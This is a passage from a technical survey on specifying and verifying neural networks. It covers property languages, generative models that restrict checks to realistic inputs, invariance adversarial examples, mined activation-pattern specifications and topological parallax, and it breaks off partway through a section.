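Some researchers are trying to make it easier to state complicated properties. Shriver and colleagues built an early language for this purpose, DNNP, which lets users write properties in a form of Python. Cordeiro and colleagues identify four problems with the original VNN-LIB:

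- It can describe only one network at a time and can't refer to hidden neurons.
- Its files are long. Local robustness for one small digit image takes a couple of thousand lines, because every pixel needs its own limits.
- It has no formally defined grammar or meaning, so users can't easily check that a file states what they intended.
- It can't refer to a dataset. Each MNIST digit needs 1,568 pixel limits, so stating local robustness for all 60,000 training images would take about 94 million.

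Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 of VNN-LIB on the mailing list vnn-list in December 2025. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) defines a formal syntax in which each query gives its version, declares one or more networks and then lists the constraints. A query can therefore compare two networks, but the syntax still has no way to declare a dataset.

Two higher-level languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, let users load datasets. A user writes the property in a form close to ordinary mathematics, and a compiler translates it for the verifiers. In Vehicle, a few dozen lines can state local robustness for an entire set of images.

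CAISAR can also move part of a property into a new network, much as the designers of LinearizeNN and ML4ACOPF did. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) gives the example of a property that feeds one network's output into another, where CAISAR can combine the two into a single network that existing verifiers accept. How much of a property to move is still an open question, because the choice affects how hard verification is.

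*Vancomycert* (2026) uses Vehicle to verify a network in a drug delivery system. The requirements use ordinary clinical units, although the network receives rescaled numbers. Vehicle loads the rescaling statistics from a file, and the user supplies fixed information about the patient when compiling the specification, so the same requirements can apply to different patients.

A check can load a dataset even when the requirement comes from elsewhere. *Vancomycert* uses the data only to determine how to rescale the inputs. In Cordeiro and colleagues' local robustness examples for CAISAR and Vehicle, the dataset supplies the images and labels, but the user still has to choose ε.

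## What goes wrong when the property ignores where the data lie?

A property that covers a whole box or ball applies equally to every input in it, although the network may only receive a few of them. A tool may report a counterexample that no camera or sensor would produce. The property can also require a wrong answer, because a ball around an example may contain inputs whose correct label is different.

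The two-neuron network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) shows how the first problem arises. Gradient ascent found the input (1, 0.1), which refutes the claim that y is at most 1.5 when both inputs are between −1 and 1. But suppose x₁ is always a quarter of x₂ when the network is in use. Then y never exceeds 1.25, so the claim is true for every input the network will receive.

### Tests that look nothing like the data

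In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) measured how often test generators produce unrealistic inputs. They used a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, called *latent variables*, and the decoder turns values of those variables back into an image. To score a test image, they encoded it, drew latent values from that distribution and calculated how probable the original image was according to the decoder. Images unlike the training data usually score low.

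An image counts as invalid if its score falls below a chosen threshold. For MNIST digits, Dola and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated the digits from FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. For SVHN, a set of photographed digits, they did the same with CIFAR-10 photographs.

They then ran three test generators on eight digit classifiers. On average, 42 per cent of the generated tests were invalid. DeepXplore, which can lighten an image or cover parts of it, produced more than 90 per cent invalid tests for MNIST with one kind of covering and less than 1 per cent with another. All the tests from DeepConcolic, another of the three generators, were invalid.

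Invalid tests can also inflate neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests switch on. For one digit classifier with 52 neurons, 100 valid tests from DeepXplore covered 36 neurons, or 0.692. Adding 100 invalid tests raised the coverage to 42 neurons, or 0.808. Only pictures that the VAE had rejected switched on the extra six neurons, so the higher coverage does not reflect more thorough testing on valid inputs. This is a single example, but across all the networks, generators and coverage measures, invalid tests covered at least as much as valid ones in 72 per cent of comparisons.

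To get more valid tests, Dola and colleagues changed what DeepXplore maximises:

(original search objective) + λ × (probability of the image according to the VAE)

The number λ sets how much realism counts toward the total, which the program raises by gradient ascent. The program keeps a test only if the classifier gets it wrong and the test's VAE score passes the threshold. This produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for MNIST and 1.6 times as many for SVHN. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. But the program used the same VAE to guide the search and check the results, so these figures aren't independent evidence that the new tests look more like digits.

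### Placing a generator in front of the network

A verifier needs more than a score, because it has to reason about a whole set of realistic inputs. In 2021, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, introduced a method called DFV that describes this set with a second network:

1. Train a generator M on the same kind of data as the network f. M can be the decoder of a VAE, which turns a list z of d latent variables into an image.
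2. Connect M to the front of f, so that the combined network computes f(M(z)).
3. Restate the property over z. If the original precondition and postcondition are P and Q, the new property is: for every z in [−c, c]ᵈ, P(M(z)) ⇒ Q(f(M(z))).
4. Give the combined network and the new property to an existing verifier or falsifier. If it finds a counterexample z, run M on z to get the image.

In the two-neuron example, the generator could be M(z) = (z/12, z/3), with z between −3 and 3. It produces only inputs in which x₁ is a quarter of x₂. The combined network computes ReLU(5z/12) + ReLU(−z/4), which is at most 1.25, so a verifier can now prove that y is at most 1.5.

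The radius c controls how much of the generator's output the check covers. A VAE's latent variables approximately follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With two latent variables, c = 3 covers about 99.5 per cent of that distribution. With 512 variables, the same c covers only about 25 per cent, because a point falls outside the box if any one of its variables is above 3 or below −3.

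Toledo and colleagues tested DFV with four falsifiers and three verifiers, using 91 generators for a clothing classifier and two for the drone network DroNet. They designed one clothing generator, with two latent variables and 24 hidden neurons, so that all seven tools could run on it. They tested the other 92 with only one falsifier, PGD, partly because some verifiers could not handle the larger ones.

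One clothing property required any image labelled "sneaker" to score higher for "sandal" than for "shirt". PGD found 71 counterexamples in 100 runs with the 24-neuron generator and 85 without a generator. The counterexamples found with the generator also looked more like clothing. To measure this, Toledo and colleagues reconstructed each image with a larger VAE and compared the reconstruction with the original. The median similarity was below 0.1 without DFV and above 0.6 with it.

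This score doesn't directly measure realism. Counterexamples from DFV tended to score higher than real test images, perhaps because a VAE reconstructs smooth, typical pictures most easily.

The verifier nnenum also proved 25 of the restated problems, counting repeated runs on the 20 properties, whereas no verifier proved any of the original properties. These proofs cover only what the 24-neuron generator can produce.

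The DroNet results show how much the choice of generator matters. PGD ran five times on each of ten properties like the steering rule described earlier:

| Images searched | Violations in 50 runs | Properties violated |
|---|---|---|
| All possible images | 50 | 10 |
| Images from a VAE | 28 | 6 |
| Images from a GAN | 9 | 2 |

A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Counterexamples found without a generator looked like random noise, while those found with one contained roads, trees or horizon lines. Earlier DNNF experiments found violations of all ten DroNet properties, but these results suggest that some of those violations may never occur in flight. However, failing to find a realistic violation doesn't prove that none exists, and the results for four of the properties depend on whether the VAE or the GAN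 is used.

### Filtering inputs

Instead of generating the inputs, a property can filter them. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* uses an autoencoder g, which compresses an image and tries to restore it. Because g learned to restore training images, a large error suggests that an image is unlike them. The restricted property is:

for every input x: ‖x − g(x)‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ the original property holds at x

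The paper tested this on small classifiers of digits and traffic signs. One property required high confidence whenever the classifier chose a particular label. The researchers found counterexamples that resembled the digits in the dataset only when they used the filter.

A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that an input is realistic. Suppose an autoencoder for the two-neuron example maps each input to the nearest point on the line x₁ = x₂/4. It reconstructs (−0.25, −1) with zero error, even if x₂ is never negative in the data.

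### Choosing a region by its probability

Neither DFV's box nor an autoencoder's error limit directly specifies what share of the data a check covers. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, use a *flow model* to get closer to such a guarantee. A flow model is an invertible network F that turns latent points into data points. Running it backwards gives the latent point for any input x, so the model can calculate the probability density at x:

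density of x = (latent density at F⁻¹(x)) × |det J|

Here J is the matrix of partial derivatives of F⁻¹, and its determinant measures how much F⁻¹ stretches or compresses volume near x. VeriFlow uses layers that keep this determinant constant. For example, a layer could map (z₁, z₂) to (z₁, z₂ + ReLU(z₁)). This shifts points without changing areas, and subtracting ReLU(z₁) from the second coordinate reverses it.

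Because the determinant is constant, the densest part of the data corresponds to the densest part of the latent space. If the latent variables follow a standard Laplace distribution, the density depends only on the sum of their absolute values. The densest region with total probability q is therefore:

|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_d| ≤ r(q)

With two latent variables, half the probability lies where the sum is at most 1.68. This region has flat sides and the flow is piecewise linear, so existing verifiers can process both.

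Abu Zaid and colleagues trained a separate flow for each digit, using images of 10 × 10 pixels. They checked whether a classifier was always confident when it labelled an image 7 or 8. Without a flow, the verifier Marabou returned noise. When they restricted the check to the densest 1 per cent of each digit's distribution, it returned pictures that resembled a 7 and an 8. The method can also restrict the check to the unusual edge of the distribution, to test whether a classifier is overconfident about odd-looking digits.

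However, even in the 1 per cent region, solvers often returned extreme latent points that produced images unlike the data. With 100 latent variables, r(0.01) is about 78, so the region includes a point where one variable is 78 and the other 99 are zero. In a random draw, the total is spread over all the variables, and the largest is usually around 5. The flow's training included almost nothing like the extreme point, but a verifier can return it as easily as any other point in the region.

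Abu Zaid and colleagues reduced the problem by using a latent distribution in which the sum doesn't grow with the number of variables. They still found that the probabilities the flow assigned didn't match the actual spread of the data. A region labelled "1 per cent" may therefore contain more or less than 1 per cent of real inputs.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) continues work on these methods. It uses generators in specifications to represent real-world changes in the data and extends verification to generators that aren't piecewise linear. The cGAN benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe also limits latent variables to small ranges, but its purpose is to check the generator.

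### Can we trust the model of the data?

A proof over generated inputs covers only the inputs the generator can produce. Suppose the two-neuron network occasionally receives (0.9, 0), although x₁ is normally a quarter of x₂. The output is 1.8, which violates the claim that y is at most 1.5. The proof is still correct for generated inputs, but the generator M never produces (0.9, 0).

Which inputs count as valid can also depend on the model of the data. Dola and colleagues repeated their experiment with PixelCNN++, a generative model that calculates an image's probability directly. The VAE had rejected 36 to 46 per cent of the tests that the generator DLFuzz produced for three MNIST classifiers and less than 1 per cent for the fourth, while PixelCNN++ rejected every DLFuzz test for all four. Both models rejected all of DeepConcolic's tests.

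Dola and colleagues note that a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 photographs can assign higher densities to the digits in SVHN than to the photographs. They chose datasets that avoid this problem, so their low error rates may not hold for other kinds of images.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* acknowledges that a guarantee depends on the quality of the generator, but notes that counterexamples can help improve the generator. If a person inspects a counterexample and sees a realistic image, the classifier is at fault. If the image makes no sense, the generator needs more training. This inspection helps with strange inputs that the generator wrongly includes, but it doesn't reveal real inputs that the generator leaves out, because the verifier never considers them. Toledo and colleagues likewise call for further work to establish whether a generator represents the data faithfully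 before anyone relies on a proof.

Another approach is to estimate how often the network will fail instead of proving that it never fails within a region. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define the network's error as:

the sum of Oₚ(x) over all inputs x that the network gets wrong

Oₚ(x) is the probability of receiving input x in use, which engineers call the *operational profile*. An error on an input that occurs once in a hundred uses therefore counts ten million times as much as an error on an input that occurs once in a billion. Bensalem and colleagues argue that existing methods can't provide the proofs that safety-critical systems need, and propose statistical guarantees instead. These guarantees also require a good estimate of how the system will be used.

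### When the property requires a wrong answer

Restricting the inputs doesn't help if the property requires the wrong label. In the first section's example of a disc with label A, local robustness at (0.5, 0) failed for a radius of 0.6 because the point (1.05, 0) lies outside the disc and has label B. If these labels are correct, a perfect classifier fails the property, and any classifier that gives label A throughout the ball mislabels that point.

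Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such a mistake an *invariance adversarial example*. The input stays within the permitted distance, and its correct label changes but the network's label does not. In an ordinary adversarial example, the network's label changes when it should not. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already argued that making a network robust to ordinary adversarial examples could leave it vulnerable to invariance adversarial examples.

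To find these inputs, Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that takes an MNIST digit and looks for a similar image of a different digit. It shifts and rotates the second image to match the first, then makes the first look more like the second while staying within the permitted distance. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of changed and unchanged digits. The table shows how often at least 70 per cent of the people agreed on a new label.

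| Largest change to any pixel | Changed by | New label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

At a radius of 0.4, a black pixel can rise from 0 to 0.4 and a white one can fall from 1 to 0.6, which leaves little contrast between the original digit and its background.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a classifier with a proof that it gives the correct original label throughout a ball of this radius around 87 per cent of the MNIST test images. On the 100 digits that the program had changed by up to 0.4, the classifier gave the original label 96 per cent of the time, but matched the people's label 63 per cent of the time. On the 50 digits changed by hand, it matched the people's label 12 per cent of the time. The proof was correct, but the property required the classifier to keep its label despite changes that people could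 see.

Training for robustness seems to make this problem worse. Among digits that the program had changed by up to 0.3 and that people now labelled differently, an ordinary network gave the new label 33 per cent of the time, while a network trained to withstand changes of that size never did. The comparison involves few digits, but other robust networks also did worse than the ordinary one.

A network can learn this behaviour without losing accuracy on the test set. MNIST digits are centred and almost entirely black and white, so changing a pixel by up to 0.4 rarely moves it across the midpoint of 0.5. A classifier that uses only whether each pixel is above 0.5 can therefore ignore almost all such changes and still recognise ordinary digits. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large dataset of this kind might not contain their altered digits. Training on slightly shifted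 and rotated digits helped, but networks trained for large radii still did worse than the ordinary network.

This also limits what a generator can fix. A generator trained only on MNIST might exclude the altered digits, in which case the check would no longer require the wrong label for them, but it wouldn't test whether the network gives the right one either. Toledo and colleagues treat a network's behaviour outside the data distribution as undefined, whereas Tramèr and colleagues want a classifier to agree with people on any input they can label. This stricter aim matters when an attacker can choose the inputs, since those may fall outside the data distribution.

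### Why a smaller radius isn't a complete solution

Reducing the radius removes wrong requirements, but it also removes useful ones. In an ImageNet example from Tramèr and colleagues, a Euclidean change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is almost invisible. A radius large enough to cover the noise also covers the pineapple, and a smaller radius leaves the network's response to the noise unchecked.

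The certified radii for large photographs are currently much smaller than this. LipNeXt, the two-billion-parameter network described earlier, has certificates for Euclidean radii of 36/255 and 1. Even so, a small change can hide a small object. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changing each colour value by up to 25/255 can reliably mislead people. Kaulen's experiments use smaller radii, 2/255 and 8/255, but these still need validation for the task.

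A better distance measure would put every input closer to all inputs with the same correct label than to any input with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a measure and one labelled example of each digit, we could classify any new digit perfectly by choosing the label of the nearest example.

Computing the radius from the distance between classes in a dataset is less demanding, but it can still give a radius that is too large. In MNIST, images of different digits can be further apart than an image and an altered version of it that people would label differently.

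## Can a property be extracted from the data or from the trained network?

Researchers have extracted properties from distances between labelled examples, from the activity of a network's neurons, and from older algorithms that a network replaces. Each source provides part of the property, and a person must choose the rest.

### The gap between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call data *r-separated* if:

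‖x − x′‖ ≥ 2r whenever x and x′ have different labels

For example, suppose (0, 0) and (0, 3) have label A, and (4, 0) and (2, 3) have label B. The closest pair with different labels is (0, 3) and (2, 3), which are 2 apart, so r can be at most 1. At any larger radius, the balls around these two points overlap, and no classifier can give the correct label throughout both.

At any radius below 1, giving each input the label of the nearest example is enough. The two kinds of point are at least 2r apart, so an input less than r from an A point is more than r from every B point. Yang and colleagues prove this for any number of labels and conclude that robustness and accuracy don't have to conflict when classes are separated.

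They also measured the gaps in four image datasets, using the largest change to any pixel as the distance. The table gives half of each gap as r.

| Dataset | Smallest gap between training images with different labels | r | Typical radius in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.737 | 0.37 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.212 | 0.11 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (photographed digits) | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
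| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images. Two of them are copies of the same picture with different labels, and keeping both would have reduced r to zero. A person therefore has to choose which examples to discard, as well as the distance measure and a radius below r.

If a network fails at a radius below r, conflicting labels in the dataset can't be the reason, because some classifier would pass at that radius. But r is only an upper limit. For MNIST it rules out a radius of 0.4 but not 0.3, even though Tramèr and colleagues found that perturbations of 0.3 can change the digit people see.

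New data can also lower r. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee separation for all future images, though they argue that very close pairs must be rare because the test sets contain none. The theorem also doesn't show that training will find a robust classifier. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns against assuming that a robust classifier can be learned from data just because one exists.

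### Patterns of active neurons

A property can also group inputs that the network processes in the same way, even if they are far apart. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) starts with a postcondition, such as "the label is 1", and searches for a precondition that guarantees it. The precondition is a pattern in which some neurons must be on, others must be off, and the rest can be either.

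Their example network has two inputs, two hidden layers and two labels. Its first layer contains ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂). If the first neuron is on and the second is off, the score for label 1 is (x₁ − x₂)/2 and the score for label 2 is the negative of that. Since x₁ − x₂ is positive, the network always chooses label 1. This on/off pattern is *minimal*, because dropping either requirement would break the guarantee. For example, if the second neuron doesn't have to be off, the pattern also covers (5.5, 4.5), where both neurons are on and the network chooses label 2.

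If a pattern includes all the earlier neurons that feed into its neurons, the inputs that fit it form a convex region with flat sides. Gopinath and colleagues call this an *input property*. It is easy to check but may cover very few inputs, since the complete pattern for one image may fit only that image and a few close variants. A *layer property* restricts neurons in just one layer, so it can cover many separate convex regions.

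They find patterns either by refining one step by step with the verifier Reluplex or by training a decision tree on the on/off states of a layer. A verifier can then check the tree's patterns. When a proof would take too long, they suggest testing a pattern on held-out data, which gives evidence but no guarantee.

They also used patterns to divide proofs about ACAS Xu into two easier steps. The first step is to prove that every input satisfying the precondition fits the pattern, and the second is to prove that the network's output meets the postcondition for every input that fits the pattern.

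### Mining a pattern for a whole class

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) look for one pattern that most examples of a class share, so that it covers new images, which norm balls around training images rarely do. In one example, the training image closest to a test image of a 1 is much more than 0.2 away, but changing that training image by 0.2 is enough to make the network label it 8. Any ball around it that is large enough to contain the test image therefore also contains a misclassified image.

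Their mining rule runs the network on all the training examples with a given label and counts how often each neuron is on. It also uses a *relaxation factor* δ, which a person sets between 0.5 and 1:

- If a neuron is on for at least a share δ of the examples, the pattern requires it to be on.
- If it is on for at most a share 1 − δ, the pattern requires it to be off.
- Otherwise, the pattern ignores it.

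In one of their demonstrations, a network with six neurons classifies 20 points. For one label, seven of the ten points switch the neurons on, on, off, off, on and off. Two more points differ only in neuron 1, which is off, and the last differs only in neuron 6, which is on. The rule gives these patterns:

| δ | Neuron 1 | Neurons 2 to 5 | Neuron 6 | Points that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ignored | On, off, off, on | Ignored | 10 of 10 |
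| 0.9 | Ignored | On, off, off, on | Off | 9 of 10 |
| 0.8 | On | On, off, off, on | Off | 7 of 10 |

Lowering δ adds requirements, which makes the region smaller. The rule applies to each neuron separately, so the share of points that fit the whole pattern can fall below δ, as it does in the last row.

A verifier can easily use a pattern as a precondition. For each neuron the pattern fixes as on or off, the verifier adds the constraints for that case, as branch and bound does when it splits a neuron. The precondition excludes the other case, so the verifier never has to split those neurons.

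### What the patterns proved

Geng and colleagues mined patterns from the MNIST training images and checked which of the 10,000 test images fitted them. Adding up their figures for the ten digits gives:

| δ | Images that fit their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, the verifier Marabou proved that the network gives label 1 to every possible input that fits the pattern for digit 1. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84 per cent) fit that pattern. Digit 1 is the only digit with a reported proof that uses the pattern alone.

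They also proved that no input can fit the patterns of two different digits at δ = 0.99. At δ = 1, they could construct an input that fits both patterns for any two digits, so those patterns can't all guarantee the right label.

Another experiment combined patterns with norm balls. It used seven MNIST images from the 2021 verification competition for which the original robustness property was false. When the precondition also required inputs to fit the pattern at δ = 0.99, Marabou proved the property for all seven images at a radius of 0.05 and for six at 0.3. The original counterexamples still exist but are excluded by the new precondition, so the network itself is no more robust than before.

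For CIFAR-10, the researchers used another seven images with known counterexamples and a network with 2,568 ReLUs. No pattern existed at δ = 1. The table shows how many of the seven cases Marabou proved at lower values of δ.

| Radius | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.024 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Each proof ruled out only one wrong label. The paper also doesn't report how many CIFAR-10 images fit the patterns, which matters because the MNIST patterns at δ = 0.90 fitted only 8 per cent of the test images.

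### Removing unnecessary neurons

A pattern covers more inputs if it has fewer requirements. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore remove neurons from a pattern as long as the verifier can still prove the property. Their most thorough method removes neurons one at a time and restores each one if the proof fails without it. One pass is enough because a neuron that the proof needs will still be needed after the method removes others.

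A faster method removes random groups of neurons from the pattern. A third method uses adversarial examples to estimate which neurons matter. If a misclassified image differs from the pattern in only one required neuron, removing that requirement would make the image match the pattern, so the neuron must stay in it. The table shows the results for digit 1 on a network with 1,024 hidden neurons.

| Method | Neurons in the pattern | Verifier runs | Test images of a 1 that fit |
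|---|---|---|---|
| Original mining rule | 745 | 1 | 70% |
| One neuron at a time | 491 | 745 | 99% |
| Random groups | 559 | 27 | 94% |
| Adversarial examples | 630 | 18 | 86% |

There is reason for some caution about these figures, because the 2022 paper reported 84 per cent for the original rule on the same digit and the 2024 paper doesn't explain the difference. Its appendix also repeats many of the same figures for different digits. Some of the remaining neurons may be unnecessary, because the program kept a neuron whenever the verifier took more than five minutes.

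A second experiment, on a small network for diagnosing breast cancer, gave similar results. For one of the two labels, the thorough method reduced the pattern from 102 neurons to 31 and raised its coverage of test cases from 81 to 95 per cent.

Verification was impractical for VGG-19, a large photograph classifier, so the researchers instead estimated patterns for five labels. They then generated 100 adversarial examples for each image they selected, and none fitted the pattern for the original label. The test covered only particular attacks, so other misclassified images might still fit that pattern.

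### Can a pattern certify the network's mistakes?

A proof about a pattern shows that the network gives a certain label to every input that fits the pattern, but not that the label is correct. Suppose a faulty network labels every image 1. The verifier would prove the property for any pattern mined for digit 1, and the minimal pattern would contain no neurons and fit every test image of a 1. Neither the valid proof nor the high coverage would reveal the fault, but counting the images of other digits that fit the pattern would.

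The patterns aren't entirely circular, since the mining rule groups examples by their dataset labels rather than the network's predictions. The test images provide further evidence, as only 24 matches at δ = 0.99, or 0.3 per cent of the total, were with the wrong digit's pattern. The 2024 paper doesn't report this count for its larger regions, so we can't tell whether removing neurons led to more wrong matches.

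Geng and colleagues looked at some of the wrong matches and replied that the dataset was probably at fault. They show images where the network disagreed with the dataset's label and where they think a person would disagree with it too. This is plausible for the images they chose to print, but they didn't ask independent people to label them, which Tramèr and colleagues did for their altered digits.

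Held-out images from the same dataset also can't reveal an error that the whole dataset shares. If the mislabelled stop signs from the earlier example appeared in both the training and test sets, a pattern that included the mislabelled signs would seem to hold on the test images too.

People could reject a bad pattern more easily if they understood what its neurons represented. The 2024 paper leaves that interpretation to future work. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues a related goal by automatically finding circuits (parts of a network that account for its behaviour) with provable guarantees, but understanding how a network reaches an answer wouldn't establish whether the answer is right.

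### Rules from older algorithms

*Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents SpecTRA, a tool that gets requirements from outside the network by studying the established algorithms that the network is meant to replace. One example is Pensieve, a network that chooses the quality of the next few seconds of an online video. It has six options, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second. A higher rate gives a better picture but takes longer to download, and playback stops if the downloaded video runs out.

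SpecTRA generates rules from recorded decisions by two older algorithms:

1. It divides the input space into small boxes and keeps those with enough recorded decisions from both algorithms.
2. For each box, it lists every option that either algorithm chose. If the list includes all six options, SpecTRA discards the box, because it rules nothing out.
3. It groups nearby boxes with similar lists and encloses each group in the smallest larger box that contains it. That box is the precondition, and the combined list of options is the postcondition.

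One of the 30 resulting rules allows only the two lowest rates when 4 to 5 seconds of video remain and the last three downloads were slow. This makes sense because a larger download might not arrive in time.

A person still has to choose the reference algorithms, the inputs to consider, the size of the boxes and the largest number of options a rule may allow. Chaudhary and colleagues describe the rules as guidance, since a network should sometimes do better than the algorithms it replaces. Enclosing a group of boxes can also add situations in which the algorithms behaved differently. On the test recordings, one of the two older algorithms followed the rules every time they applied, but the other did so only 87 per cent of the time.

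Three versions of Pensieve followed the rules in 97 to 99 per cent of the recorded test situations that the rules covered. Yet α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 20, 22 and 28 of the 30 rules for the three versions respectively, and proved only five, two and one. The recordings contain only situations that arose, whereas the verifier can combine any values within the permitted ranges, including combinations that may never occur.

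Some of the violations still look like real faults. With only one 4-second piece of video left after a slow download, the largest version of Pensieve chose the highest rate, while one of the older algorithms would have chosen the lowest. An engineer can understand this counterexample without knowing about the network's neurons, and can apply the same rule to a different network.

SpecTRA's rules can also be too weak to be useful. For Aurora, a network that controls how fast a computer sends data, the tool produced a single rule, which only forbids leaving the sending rate exactly unchanged. Aurora almost never does that, and α,β-CROWN ran out of time before proving the rule for any of the three versions tested.

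Using several reference algorithms gives some protection against their mistakes, because if only one makes a bad choice, the rule allows that choice but doesn't require it. But if they all make the same bad choice, the rule can forbid the right one, and a better network would then fail the check.

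## How does topological parallax turn the shape of a dataset into a property?

The methods in the previous section take distances, activation patterns or recorded decisions from the data, while topological parallax uses the arrangement of the whole dataset. It compares the shape of the dataset, which Smith and colleagues call X, with the shape of the set of inputs that the network accepts, which they call K. For a classifier with several labels, K can be the decision region of one label and X the examples with that label.

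The network must accept every point in X and at least a small ball around each one, so good and bad networks are equally accurate on X. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with points in the plane forming three clusters, one of them a ring. A decision tree and a neural network both classify the data perfectly, but the tree rejects many small patches between the data points. It would therefore reject many slightly altered data points and many blends of two data points.

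In two dimensions, such gaps are visible in a plot. With hundreds of input variables, often the only way to learn about K is to run the network on one point at a time. The name "parallax" comes from astronomy, where observers locate an object they can't reach by comparing views of it from several positions, a role the data points play here.

### The shape of the data

Parallax describes the shape of X with the *Rips complex*, which Ramamurthy and colleagues adapted to decision boundaries by adding labels. For a radius α, the complex joins two points if they are at most 2α apart, which means the balls of radius α around them touch. It fills in a triangle once all three sides are in place, a tetrahedron once all six edges are, and so on. As α grows, pieces merge, and loops and voids appear and later fill in.

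The four points (±1, ±1) are the corners of a square. Neighbouring corners are 2 apart, so the four sides appear at radius 1 and form a loop. The diagonals are 2√2 long, so they appear at radius √2, or about 1.41, and complete the triangles that fill the loop.

Persistent homology treats features that last over a long range of radii as more likely to be genuine. If 63 points are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, their loop appears at 0.05 and fills at 0.87. The loop of the four corners lasts only from 1 to 1.41, so it might be an accident of sampling. Points 2 apart on a square grid have a loop like this in every cell, even if they come from an area without holes.

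### Distances inside K

Parallax measures each pair of data points twice:

ρ(x, y) = half the straight-line distance from x to y
ρ_K(x, y) = half the length of the shortest path from x to y inside K

The distance ρ_K is never smaller than ρ. If it is larger, the straight segment leaves K somewhere. The difference ρ_K − ρ is the *distortion* of the pair.

For the four corners, suppose K is the square from −2 to 2 in both coordinates, with a disc of radius 0.5 around the origin removed. The sides stay inside K, so their distortion is zero. A diagonal would pass through the disc, and the shortest path has to go around. It runs straight from the corner until it touches the disc, follows the edge for a short distance and then runs straight to the opposite corner. Half its length is:

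ρ_K = √(2 − 0.25) + 0.5 · arcsin(0.5/√2) ≈ 1.504

The distortion is about 0.089.

The *parallax complex* includes an edge if ρ_K is at most a limit α and the distortion is at most a limit ε. Setting ε = 0 gives the *zero-distortion complex*, which includes only edges that stay inside K. The table shows when the loop fills.

| Accepted set K | Radius at which the loop fills, ε = 0 | Radius at which it fills, no limit on ε |
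|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 1.41421 | 1.41421 |
| Disc of radius 0.5 removed | Never | 1.504 |
| Disc of radius 0.01 removed | Never | 1.41425 |

A tiny hole affects the zero-distortion complex in the same way as a large one. Distortion distinguishes them, because a detour around a small disc barely lengthens the path.

Smith and colleagues prove that if a loop fills later in the parallax complex than in the Rips complex, K has a void that blocks it. They use "void" for any gap that a straight segment between accepted points has to cross. Unlike the voids that b₂ counts, this gap doesn't have to be enclosed, so the opening of a horseshoe qualifies. They also state that the gap contains a ball whose radius r satisfies (π − 2)r ≤ 2(d − c), where the loop fills at radius c in the Rips complex and at radius d inside K. This limits the size of the ball but not of the gap, so for the four corners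 r is at most 0.16 even though the missing disc has a radius of 0.5.

### Matching at small and large scales

At small scales, the requirement is that the network accept blends of nearby data points. X and K are *locally simplicially matched* up to a radius λ if every edge of the Rips complex up to that radius stays inside K. In the form of the earlier properties:

for every x and y in X with ‖x − y‖ ≤ 2λ, and every t from 0 to 1: K contains (1 − t)x + ty

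The first radius at which this fails is λ_sup, and λ_lo is the largest edge radius below it. For the square with the disc removed, only the diagonals fail, so λ_sup is √2 and λ_lo is 1. If the network rejects part of the segment between the two closest data points, λ_lo is 0 and the network can't be trusted to interpolate.

*Homological matching* concerns larger scales and uses three radii, with λ below λ_sup, δ above it and ω no smaller than δ. X and K are matched if, for some choice of the distortion limit, every feature that is present at λ and fills by δ in the Rips complex also fills by ω in the parallax complex. A feature still open in K after ω must therefore still be open in the data after δ, which rules out large gaps in K that correspond to nothing lasting in the data. However, a network can satisfy this condition while filling every loop, including loops that last in the data.

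The scale λ_hi is meant to separate the features of X that stay open in K from the rest. Smith and colleagues define it as the smallest δ for which X and K are matched with λ = λ_lo and ω = ∞. Taken literally, this definition doesn't separate them, because lowering δ only makes the condition easier to satisfy. In their interpretation and experiments, they instead use λ_hi as a cutoff, meaning that features that appear by λ_lo and last until λ_hi in the Rips complex stay open in the zero-distortion complex. Used this way, λ_hi is √2 for the square with the disc removed.

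The check then has three steps:

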